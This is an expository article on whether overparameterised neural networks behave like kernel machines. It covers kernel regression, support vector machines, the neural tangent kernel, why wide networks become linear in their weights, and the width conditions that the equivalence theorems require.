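# Do overparameterised neural networks behave like kernel machines? The neural tangent kernel and its limits

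## What is a kernel machine, and why compare a neural network with one?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A kernel machine instead compares a new input with each training example, using a measure of similarity fixed in advance, and outputs a weighted sum of these similarities. Kernel machines have a mature mathematical theory, which neural networks mostly lack. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as a network's hidden layers grow infinitely wide, under a particular scaling, training it by gradient descent becomes equivalent to a kernel method, whose kernel is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Much of the research since 2018 has tried to find where this resemblance stops for networks of practical size.

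### Networks and gradient descent

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network on an input x, a list of d numbers, when its weights are θ, a list of p numbers. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons has the form

f(x; θ) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), with j running from 1 to m.

Each neuron takes the inner product of x with its own weight vector wⱼ and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output weight aⱼ sets how much the neuron contributes to the output. The parameters θ are all the aⱼ and wⱼ, so this network has m(d + 1) weights, where m is its width. The factor 1/√m keeps the output at a moderate size as m grows, and other choices of scale lead to different behaviour in wide networks. Deep networks stack several hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's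 outputs as its inputs.

Training starts from random weights and a set of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. A loss function measures the misfit. With squared loss it is

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L fastest, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. The stochastic version, which practitioners prefer, estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch. Theorists usually study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023), gradient flow often approximates both algorithms well at reasonable step sizes.

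Fitting the data exactly means solving n equations, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ, in p unknowns. A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than equations. This is easy to achieve. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and a one-hidden-layer network of width 1,000 with a single output has 785,000 weights. We then expect a surface of weight settings with zero loss, and the training algorithm determines which of them the network ends up with. Having more weights than equations does not guarantee a solution, though. In a simple counterexample from Misiakiewicz and Montanari, the output depends on only k of the weights. If k is smaller than n, the equations may have no solution, however many unused weights the model has.

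### Feature maps and kernels

A feature map φ turns an input into a longer list of numbers, its features, so that a linear rule on the features can express a nonlinear rule on the input. An example for two-dimensional inputs is φ(x) = (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²). A weighted sum of these features can separate points inside a circle around the origin from points outside it, which no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can do.

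The kernel of a feature map is the inner product of two feature vectors, K(x, z) = ⟨φ(x), φ(z)⟩. For the map above, multiplying out gives K(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩², so a computer can find the inner product without listing the features. The reduction in computation grows quickly with dimension. For MNIST images, the same map has 784², or 614,656, features, while computing the kernel takes one inner product of 784 terms and one squaring. The Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2s²), corresponds to infinitely many features but can still be computed directly from this formula.

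A measure of similarity K is a kernel if it is symmetric and if, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the n by n matrix of values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is positive semi-definite. This means that Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative for any numbers cᵢ. The matrix is called the kernel matrix or Gram matrix, and this section writes it as **K**. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) explain in *Kernel methods in machine learning* that kernels are exactly the functions that equal an inner product in some feature space.

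A kernel machine is a predictor of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

with one coefficient αᵢ for each training example. The same function is linear in the features: f(x) = ⟨β, φ(x)⟩, where β = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). Training sets the coefficients and leaves the kernel alone. *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) puts this into the definition, describing kernel machines as algorithms that select a function from a pre-defined space.

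The representer theorem shows that the best β can be built from the training examples alone, even when the feature space is infinite-dimensional. Suppose β is chosen to minimise a loss that depends only on the outputs at the training points, plus a penalty that grows with the length of β. Any part of β at right angles to all the φ(xᵢ) has no effect on those outputs and only adds length, so the best β has no such part. A search over infinitely many dimensions therefore reduces to a search for n numbers.

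### Kernel regression

Kernel regression uses squared loss. It minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖β‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Substituting the weighted-sum form gives a quadratic function of the coefficients, and setting its gradient to zero yields a linear system with the solution

α = (**K** + λI)⁻¹y,

where y is the list of targets and I the identity matrix. As λ shrinks to zero this becomes α = **K**⁻¹y, provided **K** is invertible, which it is for the Gaussian kernel whenever the inputs are distinct. The predictor then passes through every data point, and among all functions in the feature space that do so it has the smallest norm ‖β‖. For common kernels a small norm means a smooth function.

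Gradient flow reaches the same answer without any penalty if it starts from β = 0. This is because every gradient is a linear combination of the φ(xᵢ), so β stays in the space they span (Belkin, 2021, *Fit without fear*). That space contains exactly one interpolating solution, the one with the smallest norm. From another starting point, the flow ends at the interpolating solution nearest to that point.

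The speed of training also has an exact description. Let r be the list of residuals, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Under gradient flow β changes at the rate −Σᵢ rᵢφ(xᵢ), and taking inner products with the φ(xⱼ) gives

dr/dt = −**K**r, so r(t) = exp(−**K**t) r(0).

Each eigenvector of **K** is a pattern of errors across the training set, and training shrinks that pattern exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. If the training set has two inputs, with K(x₁, x₁) = K(x₂, x₂) = 1 and K(x₁, x₂) = 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The average of the two errors shrinks at rate 1.9 and their difference at rate 0.1, so the machine learns what the inputs have in common 19 times as fast as it learns to tell them apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls this least-squares calculation the algebraic skeleton of the NTK proof, in which the network's gradients replace the features.

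### Support vector machines

The support vector machine (SVM) is the best-known kernel machine for classification. The labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Counting mistakes would be the natural loss, but Hofmann and colleagues note that minimising that count is NP-hard, even approximately. The SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), which is never smaller than the number of mistakes and is much easier to minimise. It is zero when an example lies on the correct side with f at least 1 in size, and grows linearly from there. Training minimises

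½‖β‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨β, φ(xᵢ)⟩),

where the constant C sets the price of a violation. In feature space, the surfaces f = 1 and f = −1 are parallel and a distance 2/‖β‖ apart. That gap is the margin, and so a small ‖β‖ means a wide one. If the classes are separable and C is large enough, the solution is the separating boundary with the largest margin.

Rewriting the hinge terms as linear constraints leaves a quadratic objective to minimise, so the task becomes a quadratic programme. An equivalent "dual" programme has one unknown αᵢ per example, between 0 and C, and depends on the inputs only through the kernel matrix. Its solution gives f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x). Every example strictly outside the margin on its correct side has αᵢ = 0, so only the support vectors contribute to the sum. These are the examples on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side. Deleting any other example and retraining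 would leave the classifier unchanged. Kernel regression lacks this property because all n of its coefficients are generally nonzero.

### What convexity buys, and where a network loses it

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a bad solution. Squared loss and hinge loss are convex functions of the output f(xᵢ). In a kernel machine the output is linear in β, and a convex function of a linear function is convex, so these losses are also convex in β. The penalty ‖β‖² adds strict curvature in every direction, which leaves exactly one minimum. The trained predictor therefore depends only on the data, the kernel and the penalty. Different software, starting points and step sizes will give the same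 function, up to rounding, and a theorist can study that function without following the algorithm.

A network with squared loss has the same convex loss as a function of its n outputs, but the map from weights to outputs can make the loss non-convex in the weights. For example, the network f(x) = a·w·x has two weights and no nonlinearity. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, its loss is (aw − 1)² up to a constant factor. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, while the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 1, so the loss is not convex. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent started there would never move, even though moving towards either solution would reduce the loss. Adding σ and more layers makes the map more complicated, and Jacot and colleagues describe the resulting loss as "in general highly non-convex" in the weights. Which solution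 a network reaches may then depend on its initial weights, the step size and the noise in the gradients.

### Freezing the hidden layer

There is one easy way to get convexity back. Draw the hidden weights wⱼ at random, freeze them, and train only the output weights aⱼ. The network is now a linear model in m fixed features, φⱼ(x) = σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)/√m, with the kernel

Kₘ(x, z) = (1/m) Σⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)σ(⟨wⱼ, z⟩).

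With squared loss and a squared-norm penalty, training is a convex quadratic problem, and the result is kernel regression with the kernel Kₘ. *Ridge Kernel Averaging and Uniform Approximation* (2025) points out that training networks of this kind in this way needs no backpropagation through the features. With hinge loss, the result is an SVM. The network does not have to be wide in either case.

Kₘ is an average over m independent random neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges, as the width m grows, to a fixed function that depends only on σ and the distribution of the wⱼ. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht introduced such random features in 2007 to approximate kernel machines on datasets too large for an n by n matrix. If σ is replaced by complex waves with normally distributed frequencies, the limit is a Gaussian kernel. Belkin illustrates this convergence with random ReLU features on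 one-dimensional data. With 3 trainable parameters, the fit is reasonable. With 30, slightly more than the data require, the curve swings wildly between the points. With 3,000, it looks smooth and is hard to distinguish by eye from the infinite-width solution. In a related experiment on a subset of MNIST, the norm of the solution rose as parameters were added until the model could just fit the data, then fell towards the norm of the kernel machine. The extra parameters made more interpolating functions available, including smoother ones.

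The same holds for deep networks when only the last layer is trained. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* that training an infinitely wide network this way, with hinge loss and a norm penalty, gives an SVM. Its kernel is the covariance of the outputs of the randomly initialised network.

### The puzzle, and three claims to keep apart

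Practitioners train all the layers, so the wⱼ change at each step, and the features and Kₘ change with them. The finished network is still a linear model on its final hidden features, but those features depend on the labels, so the kernel was not fixed in advance. The easy argument therefore fails, although, surprisingly, something like it survives.

Experiments give researchers a reason to compare neural networks with kernel machines. Neural networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly and yet predict well when trained on real ones, which was hard to explain with older statistical theory. Kernel machines behave similarly. Belkin reports experiments in which Gaussian and Laplace kernel machines fitted deliberately corrupted labels exactly and still came close to the lowest achievable test error. The Laplace kernel did so even with 80% of the labels randomised. Some of the puzzle therefore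 has nothing to do with depth, and researchers can study that part in a model they can solve.

But if the kernel stays frozen, the network influences learning only through a function fixed before training began, and nothing that happens in its hidden layers during training matters. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." The objection concerns how much the frozen-kernel theory explains and doesn't dispute its mathematics.

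Discussions of the subject often conflate three different claims. One is that wide networks become kernel machines, a theorem proved by Jacot and colleagues and later extended to other losses. It concerns the path training takes from a random start, and it depends on the scaling as well as the width. Zhao stresses that the papers behind it do not claim that all useful networks work this way.

Another claim is that extra parameters make the loss surface benign, with few or no bad local minima. This claim concerns the shape of the surface, often far from where training starts, and the arguments for it are largely separate from those for kernel behaviour. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trace part of it to analogies with disordered magnets, in which poor minima become exponentially rare in high dimensions. They warn that the assumptions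 behind the analogy remain unverified for practical networks. They also cite a proof that, for sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activations, all the global minima belong to one connected set. Such a set can still be curved, as it is on a non-convex surface. Belkin points out that gradient methods could succeed even on networks that never become linear in their weights, so easy training does not require a fixed kernel.

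The broadest claim is that every network trained by gradient descent is a kernel machine, whatever its width. This claim rests on a formula in which the trained network is a sum over training examples, with a kernel accumulated along the path of training. Chen and colleagues note that the coefficients in this formula vary with the input being predicted. In a kernel machine as defined above, the coefficients are constants and the kernel exists before training begins.

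## Why does a very wide network become linear in its weights?

Freezing the hidden layer makes a network linear in its remaining weights at any width. When all the layers train, the output is a nonlinear function of the weights. If the network is wide enough, though, a first-order Taylor expansion describes it almost perfectly for the whole of training. Around the initial weights θ₀, this expansion is

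f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩,

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each of the p weights. The linearised model has p fixed features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀). It remains a nonlinear function of the input x, because these features depend on x in a nonlinear way.

The linear expansion becomes more accurate as the network gets wider because its curvature with respect to the weights shrinks, while the distance the weights have to move during training stays about the same.

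### An exact equation for the outputs

Under gradient flow on squared loss, the weights move at the rate dθ/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ), where rᵢ is the residual on example i. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ⟨∇f(x; θ), dθ/dt⟩. Combining the two gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ, where Θₜ(x, z) = ⟨∇f(x; θₜ), ∇f(z; θₜ)⟩.

Θₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. It measures how much the output at x changes when a small weight change corrects the output at z. On the training set the equation becomes dr/dt = −**Θ**ₜr, where **Θ**ₜ is the n by n matrix of kernel values. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves this as a lemma using only differentiation, and it holds at any width. For other losses, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces rᵢ.

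The same equation describes kernel regression, but with a constant matrix. In a neural network, the matrix depends on the weights, which start random and then change, so the equation has no simple solution in general. In the infinite-width limit, the matrix no longer depends on the random initial weights and stays constant during training.

### The kernel at the start of training

For the two-layer network, let each neuron receive ⟨wⱼ, x⟩/√d instead of ⟨wⱼ, x⟩. The factor 1/√d, which Jacot and colleagues also use, keeps this number at a moderate size for inputs of squared length about d. It is the neuron's preactivation, and we write it hⱼ(x). The derivative of f with respect to aⱼ is σ(hⱼ(x))/√m, and the derivative with respect to wⱼ is aⱼσ′(hⱼ(x))x/√(md). Taking inner products gives

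Θ₀(x, z) = (1/m) Σⱼ [σ(hⱼ(x))σ(hⱼ(z)) + aⱼ²σ′(hⱼ(x))σ′(hⱼ(z))⟨x, z⟩/d].

The first term comes from training the output weights and equals the random-feature kernel of a frozen hidden layer. The second comes from training the hidden weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* points out that the whole expression is an average over m independent copies of one random quantity, so it too converges to its expected value as m grows. That limit is the NTK, written Θ without a subscript. It depends on the distribution of the initial weights but not on the particular draw.

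For ReLU networks with standard normal weights, the expectation has a closed form. The derivative σ′ is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it is silent, so the average of σ′σ′ is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. If the angle between the inputs is ω, this probability is (π − ω)/2π. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, take the average of σσ from earlier work by Cho and Saul. For inputs of squared length d it equals [sin ω + (π − ω) cos ω]/2π. Adding the two contributions gives

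Θ(ω) = [sin ω + 2(π − ω) cos ω]/2π.

The kernel is 1 for inputs in the same direction, about 0.159 for inputs at right angles, and 0 for opposite inputs.

Jacot and colleagues compute the kernel of a deeper network one layer at a time. Let S⁽ˡ⁾(x, z) be the covariance, over random weights, of a layer-l preactivation at the inputs x and z, and let Ṡ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, z) be the average of σ′σ′ over preactivations with that covariance. Starting from Θ⁽¹⁾ = S⁽¹⁾, the recursion is

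Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ˡ⁾Ṡ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ + S⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

The last term is the contribution of the top layer's weights, and the product is the contribution of the layers below. The depth, the nonlinearity and the scale of the initial weights determine the kernel, so one can compute it before seeing any labels.

### The gradient and the Hessian scale differently

The kernel could still change during training. Whether it does depends on the model Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the output f with respect to the weights. H differs from the Hessian of the loss. The spectral norm of H, written ‖H‖, is the largest curvature of f in any direction in weight space.

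Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, work this out for a two-layer network with output weights fixed at +1 or −1 and a smooth nonlinearity such as tanh. They take a one-dimensional input, but the calculation is nearly the same in d dimensions. The squared length of the gradient is

‖∇f(x)‖² = (1/m) Σⱼ σ′(hⱼ(x))²‖x‖²/d.

This is an average of m terms, so it stays of order 1 however large m becomes.

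In the Hessian, any second derivative that involves weights from two different neurons is zero, because f is a sum with a separate term for each neuron. H therefore consists of m blocks along the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. The block for neuron j is aⱼσ″(hⱼ(x))xxᵀ/(d√m). The spectral norm of such a matrix is the norm of its largest block, so

‖H‖ ≤ β‖x‖²/(d√m),

where β is the largest value of |σ″|. Quadrupling the width halves this bound.

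The gradient adds up contributions from all the neurons, while the Hessian's norm depends only on the largest one. Liu and colleagues trace the effect to the difference between two measures of the same vector, the derivatives of f with respect to the m hidden activations. Each derivative is 1/√m in size, so the vector's Euclidean length is 1, but its largest entry is only 1/√m. They extend the argument to fully connected, convolutional and residual networks of fixed depth, where the Hessian's norm still falls as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, provided the output layer is linear.

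Within a distance R of θ₀, the gradient can change by at most R‖H‖. The kernel is an inner product of two gradients, so it changes by an amount of order R/√m, which goes to zero as m grows for any fixed R. This bound holds throughout the ball of radius R, regardless of the loss or the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues show that the tangent kernel is exactly constant if and only if f is a linear function of the weights plus a term that doesn't depend on them.

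Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, directly bounds the gap between the network and its linearised model. For a two-layer network of width m with a smooth nonlinearity, trained hidden weights and bounded output weights, the gap is at most a constant times R²/√m. ReLU has a kink at zero, where σ″ does not exist, so the proof must account for neurons that switch on or off as the weights move. Sutherland's bound for ReLU falls only as m^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the width, compared with four times for a smooth nonlinearity.

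### How far the weights move

The kernel regime is often explained by the fact that each weight in a wide network needs to move only a little, because there are so many of them. The weight vector as a whole still travels a distance that doesn't shrink with width. In a two-layer network of width m, a single weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m, and there are of order m such weights, so the squared length of the total movement is about m × (1/m), which is of order 1.

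To change the output at x from f(x; θ₀) to y, the weight vector must move a distance of at least |f(x; θ₀) − y| divided by the largest gradient norm along the way. Both quantities are of order 1, so the minimum distance is too. Liu and colleagues conclude that small movement cannot by itself explain the constant kernel, which they attribute to the vanishing Hessian. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* characterises the regime by |θ(t) − θ(0)| ≪ 1, but under this scaling that condition describes a single weight, not the whole vector.

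A rough estimate shows why the linear term dominates in a wide network. Each of about m weights moves by about 1/√m, and the output's derivative with respect to each is also about 1/√m. Gradient descent moves the weights so that their effects add up, so the first-order change in the output is about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. The second-order change involves about m nonzero second derivatives of size 1/√m, each multiplied by two movements of size 1/√m, so it is about m × (1/√m) × (1/m) = 1/√m.

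Training moves the weights very little compared with the length of the initial weight vector. For standard normal weights, the hidden layer's initial weight vector has length about √(md). With 10,000 neurons and MNIST images of 784 pixels, that is 2,800, while training moves the weights a distance of order 1. The ball in which the network is nearly linear is therefore a small region around a random point and does not contain the origin.

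Lee and colleagues measured these movements in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the input and output weights fell as 1/√m as the width m grew. The relative change in the weights between hidden layers, which number m² per layer, fell faster, as 1/m. The tangent kernel's relative change also fell at a rate closer to 1/m than to the 1/√m that their theory guarantees.

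The kernel is nearly constant inside a ball of fixed radius, but we still need to show that training stays inside the ball. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix, and suppose it is positive. As long as the kernel has barely changed, the residuals shrink at least as fast as exp(−λt/2). The weights move at a speed of at most a constant times the size of the residuals, so the total distance they travel is at most a constant times ‖r(0)‖/λ, which does not depend on m. We can therefore choose a radius R larger than this distance, then make the network wide enough for the kernel to be nearly constant throughout the ball. The weights will then fit the data before they reach the edge. Lee and colleagues turn this reasoning into a proof that also covers gradient descent with finite steps. The required width depends on λ, n and other conditions.

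### Solving the equation for squared loss

When the kernel is fixed, the residuals shrink exactly as they do in kernel regression, with **Θ** in place of **K**. The error along each eigenvector of **Θ** shrinks at a rate equal to its eigenvalue.

Jacot and colleagues tested this prediction on 512 MNIST digits. The kernel's largest eigenvalue, 0.0457, belonged to a pattern that was almost the same for every digit. The next was 0.00108, so the network should learn the second pattern about 42 times more slowly than the first. They gave networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 a target that differed from the initial output only by a multiple of the second pattern. In the infinite-width limit, the output should move towards such a target in a straight line. The wider networks deviated less from that line and followed the predicted exponential more closely along it. The narrower networks converged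 faster than the theory predicts, probably because their kernels grew during training. In a separate experiment, the kernel had grown noticeably at width 500 but hardly at all at width 10,000.

To find the output at a new input x, let k(x) be the list of kernel values Θ(x, xᵢ), and let f₀ be the list of initial outputs on the training set. Integrating the equation for df(x)/dt gives

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ**Θ**⁻¹(I − exp(−**Θ**t))(y − f₀).

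As t goes to infinity the exponential vanishes, and the terms rearrange into

f_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ**Θ**⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ**Θ**⁻¹f₀].

The first term is kernel regression with the penalty taken to zero. The bracket is what remains of the random initial output, which is the error left when kernel regression reconstructs the initial function from its values on the training set. This error is zero at every training input but generally not elsewhere, so two infinitely wide networks with different random starts can fit the data perfectly and still give different predictions on new inputs.

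The initial output of an infinitely wide network is a draw from a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The trained output is a linear function of these values, so it is normal too. Its average over random initialisations is the kernel regression predictor. Lee and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs closely matched the theory's predictions throughout training.

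### A worked example

Suppose a wide two-layer ReLU network is trained on two inputs at right angles, each of squared length d, with labels y₁ = +1 and y₂ = −1. By the ReLU formula, the kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 1.159, for equal errors on the two inputs, and 0.841, for equal and opposite errors.

Suppose first that the initial output is zero. The labels lie entirely along the second pattern, so the network's output is 1 − exp(−0.841t) on the first input and the negative of this on the second. The error halves every 0.82 units of time. The final coefficients are **Θ**⁻¹y = (1.189, −1.189).

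Now take a new input of the same length lying between the two, 30 degrees from the first and 60 degrees from the second. Its kernel values with them are 0.801 and 0.471. The prediction is

1.189 × (0.801 − 0.471) ≈ 0.39.

Linear regression on the raw inputs would give a similar answer here, cos 30° − cos 60° ≈ 0.37. The two methods differ more at the point opposite the first input, where linear regression predicts −1 and the NTK predicts about −0.19. A ReLU neuron that is active on an input outputs zero on its opposite, so what the network learned about the first input has no effect at this point, and the prediction comes from the second input alone. The model is nonlinear in x even though it is linear in its weights.

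With standard normal weights, however, the initial output is not zero and has a standard deviation of about 0.71 at each input. Lee and colleagues' formula for the covariance gives the trained prediction at the new point a standard deviation of about 0.23 around its mean of 0.39. Multiplying the network's output by a small constant reduces this spread. Arora and colleagues used 0.05 in their experiments, which in this example would reduce it to about 0.01. That constant also shrinks the kernel by a factor of 400, so training slows by the same factor. The weights must also move 20 times as far to fit the labels, which requires a wider network.

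Conventions differ between papers. Arora and colleagues include a factor in each ReLU layer that preserves the average squared length of the signal. For a two-layer network, this doubles every kernel value, so training runs twice as fast, but the mean prediction is still 0.39 because the factor of two cancels between k(x) and **Θ**⁻¹. Sutherland trains only the hidden weights, which removes the first term of the kernel and makes the off-diagonal entries zero, giving a prediction of 0.388. Training only the output weights gives 0.399 and training both gives 0.393, so the choice of layers makes little difference in this small example.

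### Why hidden activations do not move

In the same example, again with zero initial output, the weights move a total distance of √(yᵀ**Θ**⁻¹y), or about 1.54, at any large width. If a neuron is active on the first input, its preactivation on that input has a typical initial size of 1, and training moves it by 1.189aⱼ/√m. At a width of 10,000, this change is about 0.012aⱼ, or roughly 1% of the preactivation's typical size, and at infinite width it is zero.

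Yet these small movements raise the output on the first input by 0.59, and the changes in the output weights supply the remaining 0.41. Each neuron's movement is proportional to aⱼ, and the network multiplies it by aⱼ again when it computes the output. The product contains aⱼ², which is positive for every neuron, so the small changes all push the output in the same direction. The initial activations are larger by a factor of about √m, but their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Lee and colleagues write that the individual weights "collectively conspire to provide a finite change in the final output".

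Jacot and colleagues show that small changes do not grow from layer to layer in a deep network by bounding the movement of the weights and activations together. At fixed depth, every preactivation in a hidden layer moves by an amount of order 1/√m over a finite training time. The average product of two inputs' hidden activations, which measures their similarity, also stays the same in the limit. The lower layers still help to fit the data, but they leave the hidden representation as it was at random initialisation. Jacot and colleagues call this "somewhat counterintuitive", since people usually suppose that hidden layers exist to learn good representations.

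### What Jacot, Lee and Arora proved

Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems about fully connected networks of any fixed depth. The first is that the tangent kernel at initialisation converges to the deterministic NTK as the hidden widths go to infinity. The second is that the kernel stays at that limit throughout any finite period of training, provided the total training signal remains bounded, as it does for squared loss. The second theorem requires a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which formally excludes ReLU. The proofs use induction on the layers and take the widths to infinity one at a time, so they give no error estimate for a network of a given width. Jacot and colleagues also showed that the NTK of a network with at least one hidden layer is positive definite for distinct inputs on the unit sphere if the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. In that case **Θ** is invertible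 and the limiting network fits the training data exactly.

Lee and colleagues widened all the hidden layers together and compared the network with its linearised model. For squared loss, a kernel whose smallest eigenvalue is positive, and a small enough step size, they proved that the two outputs differ by an amount of order 1/√m at any fixed input in the unit ball. The result holds with probability arbitrarily close to 1, at all times during training, for gradient flow and full-batch gradient descent. The constants are not explicit, and the smoothness condition on the nonlinearity excludes ReLU, although the paper's experiments include ReLU networks.

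Arora and colleagues proved a version for ReLU networks of finite width. Their theorem covers networks with all layers trained to convergence by gradient flow on squared loss, with a small multiplier on the output to suppress the initial function. For any chosen error ε, the trained network's prediction at a given test point on the unit sphere is, with high probability, within ε of the prediction from kernel regression with the NTK. The width must exceed a polynomial in the number of examples, the depth, 1/ε and the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue. The guarantee extends to exponentially many test points at once. Jacot and colleagues' earlier proof is limited to finite training times. The later version of Lee and colleagues' theorem has no such limit, although Arora and colleagues describe both earlier proofs as having it.

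## What conditions does the equivalence need?

The theorems described so far cover networks that are wide in every hidden layer, include a factor of 1/√m, end in a linear layer, have a fixed depth and are trained in small steps. If a network breaks only one of these conditions, what goes wrong depends on which one.

### Width

The proof that a wide network stays close to its linearised model relies on two conditions that depend on each other. A stable kernel limits how far the weights move, and that limit keeps the kernel stable. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) worked out how wide a two-layer ReLU network must be for both conditions to hold. They train only the hidden weights, on n inputs of length 1, no two of which are parallel, so the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the limiting kernel matrix is positive.

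The kernel that Du and colleagues study depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. If a neuron's weight vector w moves by less than R, the neuron can switch on or off at x only if ⟨w, x⟩ started within R of zero, which has probability at most about 0.8R. They add up the possible changes over all n² entries of the kernel matrix and find that its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 as long as every neuron moves less than some R of order λ₀/n². In turn, while the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the errors shrink exponentially and no neuron can move further than R′ = √n‖r(0)‖/(√m λ₀), where r(0) is the list of initial errors.

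If R′ < R, no neuron can ever reach distance R. Until the first moment one did, the eigenvalue would be above λ₀/2, so that neuron could have moved at most R′, which is a contradiction. The eigenvalue therefore stays above λ₀/2 throughout training. Since ‖r(0)‖ is typically of order √n, R′ < R requires a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴.

For the 60,000 images of MNIST, n⁶ is about 5 × 10²⁸, and the early bounds for deep networks were even larger. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves that gradient descent fits the data in deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in n, the depth L and 1/s, where s is the smallest distance between two inputs. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) gives that polynomial as n²⁴L¹²/s⁸ and reduces it to n⁸L¹²/s⁴, though its bound for stochastic gradient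 descent still contains n¹⁷. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are too large for practical use and attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU.

A network below these widths may still train well, and may even stay close to its kernel, but the proof no longer rules out that enough neurons switch to make the kernel matrix nearly singular. In experiments on 1,000 random inputs with random labels, Du and colleagues found that wider networks converged faster, had fewer neurons switching and moved less. Later bounds on the sufficient width are lower. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) gives one of order 1/λ₀², but also shows that the guaranteed convergence is far slower than in real training. The guaranteed rate is that of the error pattern that shrinks most slowly, even if the labels hardly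 contain that pattern.

Making the kernel matrix invertible takes much less width than keeping it constant. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) requires only that the weights between the last two hidden layers outnumber the examples, up to logarithmic factors. If every layer's width is about the input dimension d, this allows nearly d² examples. For MNIST, d² is 614,656. With many more examples than d², such a network has fewer weights than examples, so its kernel matrix is singular and the linearised model cannot fit every possible set of labels.

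For classification, the required width can become almost independent of n. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, study two-layer ReLU networks with logistic loss, a smooth relative of hinge loss. They assume that the tangent features of the infinitely wide network separate the two classes with a margin γ. Gradient descent then reaches an average training loss of ε, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, if

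m ≥ 65,536 [√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)]²/γ⁸.

Doubling the number of examples from 60,000 raises this bound by about 2% when ε = δ = 0.01 and the margin stays the same. Under a bound proportional to n⁶, the same doubling would multiply the width by 64. However, the constants are so large that the formula gives 2.3 billion neurons even at the largest possible margin, γ = 1/2.

The margin also depends on the labels. Ji and Telgarsky show that it can fall to order 1/√n for random labels, which reintroduces a factor of n⁴ in the width bound. For a noisy version of the XOR problem, in which two coordinates determine the label and the rest are noise, the margin is at least of order 1/ln n. They also prove that the tangent features of a finite network cannot separate the classes unless its width grows polynomially with 1/γ, so a better proof of the same kind would still need a width polynomial in 1/γ.

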